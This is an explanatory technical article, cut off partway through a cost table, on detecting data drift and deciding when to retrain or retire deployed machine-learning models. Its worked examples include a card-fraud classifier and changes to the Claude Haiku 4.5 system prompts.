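# Deciding When a Deployed AI Model Is Stale and Must Be Retrained or Retired

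## What staleness means and how it differs from drift

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure fits to examples. A deployed model is one that an organisation has put to use, for example to check card payments or answer customers' questions. Its parameters normally stay fixed after deployment, while customers, prices, laws, fraudsters and rival products keep changing. As a result, a model that was the best choice at release can become a poor one, and engineers then call it stale. A model that makes more mistakes than before is not necessarily stale, because its task may have become harder, in which case a new model would make the same mistakes.

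### Fixed parameters and the choices they leave

In principle, a model could keep learning after deployment. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, contrasts the frozen model with an ideal learner that revises its beliefs after every observation and so is never old or new. Organisations freeze their models for practical reasons: continuously updating a large model takes too much computation, and every new version has to get through validation, deployment and internal approval. Freezing also helps people who rely on the model, because last month's test results still apply to the same parameters. The AI company Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights (another word for parameters) behind a given model name never change, and that an updated version gets a new name. It also warns that the systems around the model, such as the safety classifiers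 and the software that routes requests, can change and can slightly alter what users observe.

Some models are updated much more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its coding model on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Each version must pass a set of tests before release, and the model's parameters are still fixed between releases.

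Whoever runs a deployed model has five options.

- Keeping it means changing nothing and continuing to measure. A model that has got worse may still deserve this, if nothing better is available.
- Patching leaves the parameters alone and changes something around them: the score at which a payment gets blocked, a rule that sends certain cases to a person, a filter, or the documents and instructions that accompany each request.
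- Retraining produces new parameters for the same role from newer data. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, allow any route to the new parameters, including training from scratch and fine-tuning, which is further training of the existing model. Either way the result is a new model, and deploying it carries risk.
- Replacing hands the role to a different model, often the supplier's next generation. Everyone who built something on the old one has to test it again with the new one.
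- Retiring ends the model's availability on a planned date. After that date requests to the model simply fail, as Anthropic's *Model deprecations* warns customers. A supplier usually names a replacement, but a bank that built its own model can also retire it and give the work back to staff.

### How data drift

Write x for an input, such as the details of a card payment, and y for the correct answer, such as "fraud" or "honest". The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two, and it splits into two factors:

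P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

Drift is any change over time in P(x, y), the joint distribution of inputs and answers. The change can be in P(x) (the mix of inputs), P(y|x) (the probability of each answer for a given input), or both.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained only on pictures from sunny days. Pictures taken in winter look different, but what counts as a car has not changed. In concept drift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer. Katz gives a stylised retail example in which a 20% price cut used to multiply demand by 2.5, but multiplies it by only 1.6 after a competitor begins running frequent promotions. A forecasting model that still applies 2.5 will overestimate demand, even though it has processed many such price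 cuts before.

Label shift comes from splitting the joint distribution the other way, as P(y) P(x|y). The frequency of the answers changes while the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same. The standard illustration, which *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) uses, is an epidemic in which more people have the disease but it produces the same symptoms. In an invented example, 80% of people with flu cough and 10% of people without it do. When 5% of patients have flu, the chance that a coughing patient has it is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. When 20% have flu, the chance is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or about 67%. P(y|x) has more than doubled, so by the strict definition label shift is a kind of concept drift. It is an unusually simple kind, because the new prevalence determines all the other changes. An operator who knows the new prevalence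 can correct the model's output without changing its parameters, by multiplying the output odds by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old ones, here 4.75. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists several such corrections that avoid full retraining, some of which estimate the new prevalence from unlabelled data and the model's known pattern of errors.

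Terminology in this field is inconsistent. Many papers call a change in P(y|x) "real drift" and a change in P(x) "virtual drift". *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) tabulates the competing names and shows "concept drift" used both for any change in P(x, y) and for a change in P(y|x) alone. The narrower meaning is more useful here because changes in P(x) and P(y|x) call for different remedies.

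Drifts also differ in how they unfold over time. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes each drift by its start, its end and its width, which is the time between them. An abrupt drift has zero width, as when a new tax takes effect at midnight. In a gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist for a while, and the new one accounts for a growing share of cases, as when more and more fraudsters adopt a trick. When a single pattern changes continuously, as prices do under inflation, the drift is usually called incremental. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) adds recurring drift, in which an earlier distribution returns, for instance with the seasons. These differences affect the choice among the five options. For example, a shop that retrains its model only on December's purchases may find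 that the model it discarded works better in January.

### Three notions that people run together

Drift is a fact about the world, and it makes no reference to any model. Degradation and staleness are facts about a model's error, and they differ in what they compare that error with. Let E(m, t) be the error of model m on the data of time t. Then:

degradation = E(old model, now) − E(old model, then)

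staleness = E(old model, now) − E(best attainable model, now)

Staleness compares the deployed model with another attainable model on current data, whereas degradation compares the deployed model's performance at two different times. A model is attainable if the operator could get it with existing data, methods and suppliers, even if the gain would not repay the expense. If no attainable model does better than the deployed one, staleness is zero.

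*On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) defines almost exactly this second difference. Its condition is that a model trained on a newer stretch of data has, with high probability, a lower loss on that stretch than a model trained on an older one. The definition above is wider, since the better model may also come from a better training method or another supplier. Older industrial usage is looser. *The ML Test Score*, a Google checklist by Breck, Cai and colleagues, calls a model stale when the production pipeline fails to deliver sufficiently recent models. Under the definition above, by contrast, a two-year-old model is not stale if no other model performs better. The checklist also proposes serving older models to a small share of users and plotting quality against age to find out whether age does any harm.

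Subtracting one definition from the other gives a useful identity:

degradation = staleness + [E(best attainable model, now) − E(old model, then)]

If the old model was the best available when it went into service, the bracket is the change in the difficulty of the task. The old model's error can therefore rise because the task has become harder or because a better model is now possible, and only the second is a reason to look for a new model. Hinder and colleagues proved that a rise in the old model's error and a gain from retraining always go together if the lowest achievable error stays constant (the bracket is zero) and the training method finds near-optimal models given enough data. If the lowest achievable error changes, the old model's error can rise when retraining would not help, or stay level when it would. Many systems use this error to trigger retraining, so the assumption that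 the lowest achievable error is constant deserves more attention than it tends to get.

### One fraud model, several diagnoses

Take a model that labels card purchases as fraudulent or honest. It errs on 2% of purchases in shops and on 5% of purchases online. At launch, 20% of purchases are online, so the overall error is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 5% = 2.6%.

Over two years the online share grows to 60%. The model is exactly as good as before on each kind of purchase, but the overall error is now

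0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 5% = 3.8%.

Out of every 100,000 purchases, the model now gets 3,800 wrong, up from 2,600. This is covariate shift, and the degradation is 1.2 percentage points. Suppose also that online purchases are just harder to judge, and that no newer model could get its error rate on them below 5%. Then staleness is zero, because a retrained model would also get 3.8% of purchases wrong, and the bank would have paid for it and taken on the risk of deploying it. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) gives a geometric example of the same problem. As the cases a model has to judge move closer to the region where it makes mistakes, its losses rise, but retraining on unchanged data would only return the same model.

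In another case, online purchases stay at 20% of the total, but the fraudsters change tactics. They stop placing the large night-time orders that the model flags and instead imitate a type of small daytime order that used to be almost always honest. Online error rises from 5% to 11%, so the overall error is again 3.8% (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 11%). This time, a model trained on recent confirmed frauds could bring online error back to 5%, so the whole 1.2-point increase is staleness.

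A monitor that tracks only the inputs cannot detect this second change. If P(x) is the same, every average, histogram or statistical test computed from x has the same distribution as before. So do the model's own scores, because a fixed model's score depends only on x. Only labelled cases, in which somebody has established whether the purchase was fraudulent, can reveal the change. Changes in real fraud are slightly easier to detect. Barboza and colleagues show that P(x) stays the same under such a change when no input is an effect of y, but may move when one is. A fraudster chooses the amount and the hour, so a new tactic may leave some trace in the mix of purchases, though the trace can be faint because frauds are few among very many honest payments.

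Whether retraining can improve a model after covariate shift alone depends on the type of model. Hinder and colleagues show that for very flexible types, such as decision trees, one model can in principle serve both the old and the new mix of inputs. A linear model, which separates the classes with a straight boundary, may have to give up accuracy in one region to gain it in another. Suppose the fraud model is linear, and that retraining on the new mix would cut online error to 4% but raise shop error to 2.5%. At the launch mix, the retrained model would have had a higher overall error than the old one, 2.8% against 2.6%. At 60% online, its overall error is 3.4% against the old model's 3.8%, so the old model is stale by 0.4 points.

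Flexibility does not help with inputs that were missing from the training data. Hinder and colleagues trained eight types of model on eleven benchmark datasets, then shifted the inputs, the relation between inputs and answers, or both. When only the inputs shifted (covariate shift), accuracy fell significantly in nearly every combination of model and dataset, even for flexible models. The fraud model avoids this drop only because a fifth of the purchases in its training data were online.

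The table lists these cases and adds one more in the last row, where fraudsters switch from a scheme that was hard to catch to one that leaves obvious traces the old model does not use. The old model's error stays at 2.6%, so an alarm for rising error would not go off, even though a new model could cut online error to 1%. Shop error under the old model is 2% in every row.

| Case | Online share | Online error | Overall error | Best attainable | Degradation | Staleness |
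|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 20% | 5% | 2.6% | 2.6% | – | 0 |
| More online purchases, no better model | 60% | 5% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.2 | 0 |
| More online purchases, limited model | 60% | 5% | 3.8% | 3.4% | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| New tactics | 20% | 11% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| New tactics with plainer traces | 20% | 5% | 2.6% | 1.8% | 0 | 0.8 |

With real data, the analyst doesn't know the best attainable performance. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) offers a partial substitute by splitting a fall in performance into three parts: more cases of a familiar but hard kind, a changed relation between x and y, and cases that were rare or absent in training. Its running example is a model that predicts employment, trained in West Virginia, whose accuracy drops from 70% there to 61% in Maryland. If hard but familiar cases cause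 most of the fall, reweighting the old training data may help. If the relation has changed, the model may need new labelled data or new input variables. Katz suggests a more direct test, fitting a small "shadow" model to recent data. If the shadow model clearly beats the deployed model, the deployed model is behind what is now attainable. If both do badly, the problem is probably in the inputs, the labels or the pipeline.

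All of these figures depend on which errors count, and for whom. The 2.6% figure gives equal weight to a missed fraud and a blocked honest customer, and a bank that weighs them differently could judge the same model differently. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis make a similar point about how a model is used, with the example of an estate agency whose customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio flats change, the data have drifted, but the agency's model is barely stale.

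### A chat assistant can go stale in three ways

One error rate can measure a fraud model, which only has to tell fraudulent purchases from honest ones, but it can't cover the thousands of tasks done by a chat assistant built on a large language model. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model that Anthropic has offered since October 2025, is a good second example because Anthropic publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions that precede each conversation in Anthropic's apps. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* covers October 15, 2025 to November 9, 2026. The model's weights did not change during that period, so the changes to the prompts are a public record of how Anthropic patched the model.

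Some of the text supplies facts. The model's reliable knowledge ends in January 2025, and every version of the prompt names the current US president. The latest version also includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two newer models in June 2026 to comply with export controls, and a statement that the model knows of this only from the notice. Questions about current events are a clear case of concept drift, because the correct answer changes while the wording stays the same. (If the date counts as part of the input, the same question asked in 2026 is an input that training never covered.) A newer model can make such a patch unnecessary. Simon Willison compared the prompts of two larger Claude models and found that the line about the president appeared in the prompt for Opus 4.6 but not in the one for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge runs to January 2026.

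Other changes concern safeguards, the measures that limit harmful use or behaviour. In October 2025 the prompt covered child safety in two sentences. By November 2026 it had a long list of specific rules and a new section forbidding the model to state a dose of medicine for a child unless the product's label is in the conversation. These additions are not all evidence that the world changed, since some may fix faults that existed at release. But people who want to misuse an assistant learn from one another, so a model whose refusals were adequate at release can become easier to get around even if its answers to other users stay just as good.

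An assistant can also go stale relative to its successors, even without drift. The first prompt listed Haiku 4.5 among Anthropic's two most recent models. The latest one describes it as part of an earlier generation and names Haiku 5.5 among the current models. Suppose a customer uses Haiku 4.5 to sort incoming letters, and the letters have not changed, so the model sorts them as well as it ever did. It is still stale for that job if Haiku 5.5 sorts them better, but not merely because it is older.

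These three kinds of staleness need separate measurements, because a successor with fresher knowledge may have weaker safeguards. The comparison should also be between whole systems. An assistant built on an old model may, with web search and good instructions, answer questions about this week's news as well as its replacement would. If it does, it is no longer stale for that purpose.

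## Detecting harmful drift

A bank can monitor both the purchases its fraud model screens and the model's mistakes on them. It sees the purchases immediately. The mistakes matter far more, but the bank learns of many of them weeks later and never learns of some. Much of the difficulty in monitoring is that the fastest signals are only loosely related to harm.

### Comparing the inputs

The standard check on inputs in industry is the population stability index (PSI), a familiar tool in credit scoring. The analyst sorts cases into categories and writes e for a category's expected share, measured in a reference period, and a for its actual share now. Then

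PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a / e)

where the sum runs over all the categories. A category whose share has not changed adds nothing, and a change in either direction adds a positive amount. When online purchases grow from 20% to 60% of the total, as in the fraud example,

PSI = (0.4 − 0.8) ln(0.4 / 0.8) + (0.6 − 0.2) ln(0.6 / 0.2) = 0.28 + 0.44 = 0.72.

On a customary scale, which *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) traces to Lewis, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and a PSI above 0.25 means substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper limit at 0.2. The bank's PSI of 0.72 is far above both limits, but if no better model exists for online purchases, staleness is zero and retraining would achieve nothing. If fraudsters change tactics while the online share stays at 20%, this PSI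 is exactly 0, even though the model is now 1.2 points worse than an attainable replacement.

The fixed alarm levels also ignore the amount of data. In *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, Ba (2026) builds on Yurdakul and Naranjo's result that, when nothing has changed, PSI × nm/(n + m) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom, where n and m are the sample sizes and r is the number of categories. With ten categories and 100 purchases in each sample, unchanged data would give a PSI above 0.25 about 19% of the time. With two categories and 100,000 purchases in each sample, a move in the online share from 20% to 20.5% gives a PSI of only 0.00015, yet it is statistically significant at the 1% level. Calibrating the index corrects the false alarm rate in small samples, but it can still flag changes that are too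 small to matter in large ones. PSI also becomes infinite when a category is empty in one of the samples. Ba recommends a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays finite.

For a numerical input such as the amount of a purchase, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test avoids categories altogether. Let F(x) be the share of purchases of at most x euros. The test takes the largest gap between the old and new curves:

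D = max |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|

If 60% of purchases used to cost 50 euros or less and 72% do now, the KS statistic D is at least 0.12. With 1,000 purchases in each sample, chance alone produces a D above 0.06 only about 5% of the time, so the test would flag this input. With 100,000 in each, the limit drops to 0.006. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) uses both KS and PSI, partly for the stated reason that KS sometimes struggles with data that are not normally distributed. That reason is doubtful, because when nothing has changed, D behaves the same way for every continuous distribution.

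Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare whole cases, with all their inputs together. It needs a kernel, a function k that is large for two similar cases and small for two different ones. The analyst averages k over pairs of old cases, pairs of new cases and mixed pairs:

MMD² = mean k(old, old) + mean k(new, new) − 2 × mean k(old, new)

If both sets come from the same distribution, an old case resembles a new one, on average, as much as it resembles another old one, and the result is zero apart from sampling noise. Suppose that half of all purchases are large, half happen at night, and size and hour are at first unrelated. Later, all the large purchases and no others happen at night. Half are still large and half still happen at night, so testing each input separately finds no change. With a kernel that equals 1 for two purchases that match in both respects and 0 otherwise, the average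 is 0.25 among old purchases, 0.5 among new ones and 0.25 between old and new, so MMD² is 0.25 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.25. To see whether chance could explain such a value, the analyst repeatedly shuffles the cases between the two sets and counts how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large.

### Hundreds of tests at once

A typical fraud model uses hundreds of inputs, or features, and its operator may test each one for changes every day. In *When to Retrain*, an experiment on retraining rules, Dasari (2026) screened a public fraud dataset with 428 features. Testing each of those features at the 5% level would produce about 21 false alarms on average in each round, even if none of the features had changed (428 × 0.05 = 21.4).

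The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a feature counts as changed only if its p-value is below about 0.00012. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme when nothing has changed.) The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Ba recommends, is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is below its rank × 0.05/428, and flags that feature and all those ranked before it. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features at or below 5%, provided the tests are independent or related in certain ways.

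But these corrections only remove alarms about changes that never happened. Dasari split the dataset's 590,000 transactions at the midpoint and ran KS tests on the two halves. The tests flagged 190 of the 428 features at a level of 0.001, where chance would account for less than one, so the inputs had certainly drifted. Yet the model's performance either did not fall or fell only at some points in time. An operator who retrained on those alarms would have been responding to real changes in the data that had little bearing on the model's errors.

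### Following the mistakes

If labels arrive promptly, monitoring the errors themselves makes more sense. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and colleagues published in 2004, adapts the control charts that factories use to spot a faulty machine. After i labelled cases, it computes the error rate so far, p, and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/i). It stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning once p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and signals drift at p_min + 3s_min.

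Suppose the fraud model has made errors on 2.6% of its first 10,000 labelled purchases. Then s_min is 0.16 percentage points, and the alarm level is about 3.1%. If the error rate on new purchases jumps to 3.8%, DDM needs nearly 4,000 more labelled purchases to raise an alarm, because p is an average over the model's whole history. If the jump came after 100,000 purchases at the 2.6% rate, DDM would need more than 9,000. DDM therefore reacts more slowly the longer a model has performed well, which is a drawback for detecting ageing models.

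ADWIN (short for adaptive windowing), by Bifet and Gavaldà, deals with this by discarding old results. It keeps a window of recent cases and tries many ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. Whenever the error rates of the two parts differ by more than a cutoff, ADWIN declares a change and drops the older part. In its simplest form,

cutoff = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

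where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of cases in the two parts and n is their sum. The confidence parameter δ is an upper limit on the probability that ADWIN declares a change at a given check although the error rate has stayed constant. A smaller δ means fewer false alarms and slower detection. With δ = 0.002 and 10,000 purchases in each part, the cutoff is 4.2 percentage points, so the rise from 2.6% to 3.8% would go unnoticed. The usual implementation replaces this worst-case formula with a less cautious one that uses the observed variance, which is small when errors are rare. Its cutoff for the same 10,000 purchases in each part is about 1.2 percentage points, so it would just catch the rise.

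δ is hard to set in practice. On synthetic data, Dasari found that a δ of 0.002 gave no false alarms during calibration, while 0.001 sometimes missed an abrupt drift completely. On the fraud data, ADWIN did much worse, using all its allowed retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 configurations. Dasari attributes this to the rarity of fraud, which made up 3.5% of transactions. But under the worst-case formula, rarity alone cannot push false alarms above the limit that δ sets, because that limit holds for any independent results with a constant error rate. Fraud often comes in bursts, which would break that limit.

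### Tests that allow constant checking

However, δ limits false alarms only at a single check, and a monitor checks continually. A bank that runs an ordinary test at the 5% level on fresh data every day can expect about 18 false alarms a year. Sequential tests limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone checks.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, applied such tests to a model's expected loss instead of its inputs. The operator chooses a tolerance, say half a percentage point of error. The monitor raises an alarm only when the lower confidence limit for the current loss exceeds the upper limit for the original loss by more than the tolerance, so benign drift seldom triggers an alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) uses a different test for the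 same purpose and shows that the expected detection delay is shorter for larger increases in loss.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) starts from another sequential method, the conformal test martingale, which can be understood as a gambler betting that the data have changed. For each new labelled case, the monitor measures how strange the case is, for example by the distance between prediction and outcome. It then computes p, the share of cases so far that are at least as strange. If there is no drift, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. To bet on strange cases, the gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 − p after each case, so a p of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a p of 0.9 by 0.6. Without drift these bets are fair, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the wealth ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. Setting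 the alarm level at 100 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to at most 1% over the model's entire life. If drift produced a steady run of p-values of 0.1, the wealth would grow from 1 to over 100 in 14 cases.

An ordinary martingale also reacts to harmless covariate shift. WATCH avoids this by giving more weight to earlier cases that resemble the current inputs. A second martingale tracks only the inputs, which helps diagnose the cause of an alarm. If both martingales raise an alarm, the inputs have moved too far for reweighting to correct. If only the main one does, the relation between inputs and answers has probably changed. In a test on medical-spending data, the inputs shifted harmlessly after the 500th of 3,000 cases, and the model's prediction intervals still contained the true value more than 90% of the time. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm, but the weighted one did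 not.

WATCH also detected harmful changes faster. With the lifetime false-alarm probability set at 1%, it needed an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases on three datasets, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. Much of this advantage depends on the strict lifetime guarantee. Under a looser standard, which only requires a long average time between false alarms, WATCH needed 102 cases on the medical data compared with 111, and the gap disappeared on the bicycle-rental data.

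### Late and missing labels

All of these error monitors require the correct answers. In card fraud, a customer may take weeks to notice and dispute a charge, so an error rate computed today describes the purchases of a month or two ago. When the model blocks a purchase, the bank may never find out whether it was legitimate. A lender waits years to learn whether a borrower will repay a loan.

The most dependable remedy is to pay for some labels, for example by having investigators check a random sample of purchases within days. This is slow, because detecting a rise from 2.6% to 3.8% takes well over a thousand checked purchases.

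A cheaper method, confidence-based performance estimation, uses the model's own confidence. A calibrated model gets about 97 right out of every 100 purchases it labels with 97% confidence, so its average confidence is an estimate of its accuracy. But *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) points out that models calibrated on their original data are usually no longer calibrated after a shift.

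Garg and colleagues' alternative, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), uses old labelled data to find a confidence threshold such that the share of cases below it equals the model's known error rate. For the fraud model, 2.6% of the old purchases would fall below the threshold. If 3.8% of this month's purchases do, ATC estimates the error at 3.8%, without any new labels. On image and text benchmarks that included corrupted pictures, re-collected test sets and unfamiliar subgroups, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. ATC works to the extent that low confidence goes with mistakes. Had the fraud model been equally confident about shop and online purchases, ATC would have missed the effect of the growth in online shopping.

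No refinement of this idea can catch every concept drift. Garg and colleagues proved that, for an arbitrary model, unlabelled data determine its accuracy only if some assumption about the shift already determines P(y|x), the relation between inputs and answers. In the earlier flu example, only 30% of coughing patients have flu at launch, so a model that knows only whether a patient coughs will predict "no flu" for everybody and be wrong about the 5% of all patients who have it. Suppose the share of coughing patients then rises from 13.5% to 24%. If dusty air is making people cough more, and a coughing patient is as likely to have flu as before, about 8% of patients have flu. If flu itself has spread, 20% do. The model still predicts "no flu" for everybody, so these percentages are also its error rates, yet its inputs, predictions and confidence are identical in both cases. Any method that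 uses only those will give the same estimate for both, and must be wrong in at least one.

ATC fails on the new fraud tactics in the same way. Because the model stays confident about the small daytime orders, ATC's error estimate stays at 2.6% while the true error is 3.8%. Unlabelled monitoring is useful for the changes it can detect, but a bank facing deliberate opponents still has to pay for labels.

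### What monitoring looks like in practice

Most organisations do not yet use any of these methods well. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies and adds a new survey. In the best-known interview study, Shankar and colleagues spoke to 18 machine-learning engineers, who said that maintaining models was repetitive manual teamwork and that they spent much effort investigating alerts. Zimelewicz and colleagues later surveyed 188 practitioners and found that most models in production had no monitoring, and that teams who did monitor mostly watched inputs and outputs.

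Naveed and colleagues surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries. Seventy per cent had encountered problems in running systems, most often declining model performance. They preferred automated monitoring, but many still checked by hand because the tools were complicated or did not fit their application. They struggled to set alert thresholds and grew tired of excessive alerts, as one would expect from the arithmetic of 428 features. The sample was recruited largely through LinkedIn and leans towards small teams and people with a few years' experience, so the results may not apply well to large banks or AI companies.

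There is also little evidence that monitoring tools work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented an approach or a tool. Of those 78, 45 contained no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production. A team choosing a drift detector today relies mostly on benchmark results and vendors' claims.

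### Faults that look like drift

A data error can also trigger an alarm when nothing in the outside world has changed. If a payment processor starts sending amounts in cents instead of euros, a 40-euro purchase is recorded as 4,000 euros, PSI and KS jump, and the model makes many more errors. Retraining on the new records might appear to help, but the retrained model would fail once the field was fixed.

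Such faults are fairly easy to separate from drift if the model is fixed and the operator has kept records. Replaying last month's stored inputs through the current system should reproduce last month's outputs, apart from any deliberate randomness. If it does not, the fault lies in the software or hardware that runs the model. If the outputs match, the operator can then recompute some recent inputs from the raw records to expose a broken data pipeline. Drift is the likely explanation only if both checks pass. The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues found that monitoring concentrates on the model's inputs and outputs, and that no source covered the whole production system, so many teams probably lack the records for these checks.

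Anthropic had a bad run of such faults in August and September 2025, when users complained that its Claude models had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's postmortem, which blamed three overlapping bugs:

- A routing error misdirected some requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of them.
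- A misconfiguration of servers that use Google's TPU chips corrupted some of the output of Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 for between four days and about a week.
- A hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates the model's code for those chips, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The models' parameters were fine throughout, so retraining would not have fixed the problem. Each bug produced different symptoms on different hardware, and users' reports did not point to a single cause. The Sonnet 4 problem began on August 5, according to the status notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), did not report that the company had identified the root causes until September 12, more than five weeks later. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the faults and its privacy rules slowed the investigation, according to passages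 reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also complained about its quality in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes: a lower default amount of reasoning, a bug that discarded the tool's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour, and a new system prompt instruction to keep text short. Human and automated code review, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff had all missed the bug. Weeks of internal testing had also missed the instruction's effect, a 3% drop on one evaluation. Engineers found it only when they removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. The changes did not affect customers who called the models directly.

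### When there is no correct label

These faults lasted so long partly because a chat assistant's answers rarely have a single correct label. DDM and ADWIN need a stream of answers marked right or wrong, but a rewritten cover letter cannot be marked that way, so operators have to build substitutes for these labels.

An operator can detect some harmful drift by putting a fixed set of test questions to the system every day. Because the questions never change, a fall in the score cannot come from drift in what users ask, so it points to the serving software, the system prompt or the grader. Small falls take many answers to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptable answers from 90% to 87%, at the 5% significance level, an operator needs about 1,800 graded answers before the fall and 1,800 after it, if the two samples are independent. A fault that spoils half the answers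 on 1% of requests lowers the average by about half a percentage point, and most such tests will miss it. Splitting the scores by hardware type and software version makes such a fault easier to find.

A fixed test set can't show that users have begun to ask about something new, so the operator has to sample live conversations, as far as privacy rules allow, and have people or another model grade them. Naveed and colleagues list the usual criteria, including relevance, toxicity, compliance with policy and faithfulness to the source material. If the assistant looks up documents before answering, the search and the answer need separate grades, since a good model may give a poor answer when it is given the wrong document. Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using other software, need checks on the steps too, because an agent can reach the right result after taking an unsafe action or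 repeating steps needlessly at great expense.

A model that grades answers makes errors, and its scores can change when its supplier updates it, even if the assistant stays the same. Using a fixed, dated version of the grader prevents such shifts, and a small number of human judgements can correct its bias. Suppose a grader marks 6% of 10,000 answers as bad. People then check a random 300 of them and find 9% bad, where the grader had marked 7%. Adding this difference of two percentage points to the original 6% gives an estimate of 8% for the whole set. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies it to monitoring deployed models.

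Some uses of a language model are much easier to monitor. The customer who sorts incoming letters with Haiku 4.5 gets a label whenever a department sends a letter back as misdirected. The customer can run ADWIN on those returns, as a bank would on disputed payments.

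## When retraining is worth its cost

An alarm from a drift detector is evidence that something has changed, but it leaves open whether a new model would save more than it costs. Operators use four kinds of rule to decide when to retrain:

- on a schedule, such as every month, whatever the monitors show;
- when the error rate crosses a fixed threshold;
- when a drift detector such as ADWIN raises an alarm;
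- when the expected savings exceed the cost.

Only the last rule accounts for the cost of retraining. It is also the hardest to apply, because it requires predicting, before retraining, how well the new model will perform.

### How fast models decline

People who retrain models on a schedule assume that models get worse with age. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, made an early attempt to measure how common this is. They tested 128 pairs, each combining one of four standard types of model with one of 32 datasets. In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data up to a random date and tested it on data from a random later date. They divided its squared error on the later data by its squared error at the time of training. They reported degradation in 91% of the pairs.

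Accuracy often declined unevenly. One neural network predicted the weather accurately for about a year and then began to fail, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate throughout. A retraining interval that suits one model can therefore be wrong for another doing the same job.

The 91% figure does not show that retraining would have helped. Vela and colleagues compared each model's later error with its own earlier error, but they did not train a second model on the later data. We therefore can't tell whether error grew because the models were stale or because the task had become harder. The figure also combines gradual increases in error with sudden failures. And 26 of the 32 datasets concern either flight delays at US airports or the prices of large US stocks, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

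Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, compared sales-forecasting models retrained at different intervals, from every new observation to never. The study tested ten types of model on two retail datasets, with about 28,000 daily and 15,000 weekly sales series. Less frequent retraining kept the forecasts about as accurate and cut computing costs. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) estimates that it can cut those costs by up to 75%, and finds that never retraining is sometimes best for keeping forecasts stable from one update to the next. Global forecasting models learn from thousands of products at once, which probably makes them less sensitive to changes in any one product, a protection that fraud models lack against people deliberately trying to evade them.

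### A threshold from two costs

Suppose the bank can retrain its fraud model for 20,000 euros. If the model is stale, keeping it until the next review will cost 100,000 euros in extra mistakes. The bank doesn't know whether the model is stale, so it faces four possible costs:

| | Model is still fine | Model is stale |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Wait | 0 | 100,000 |

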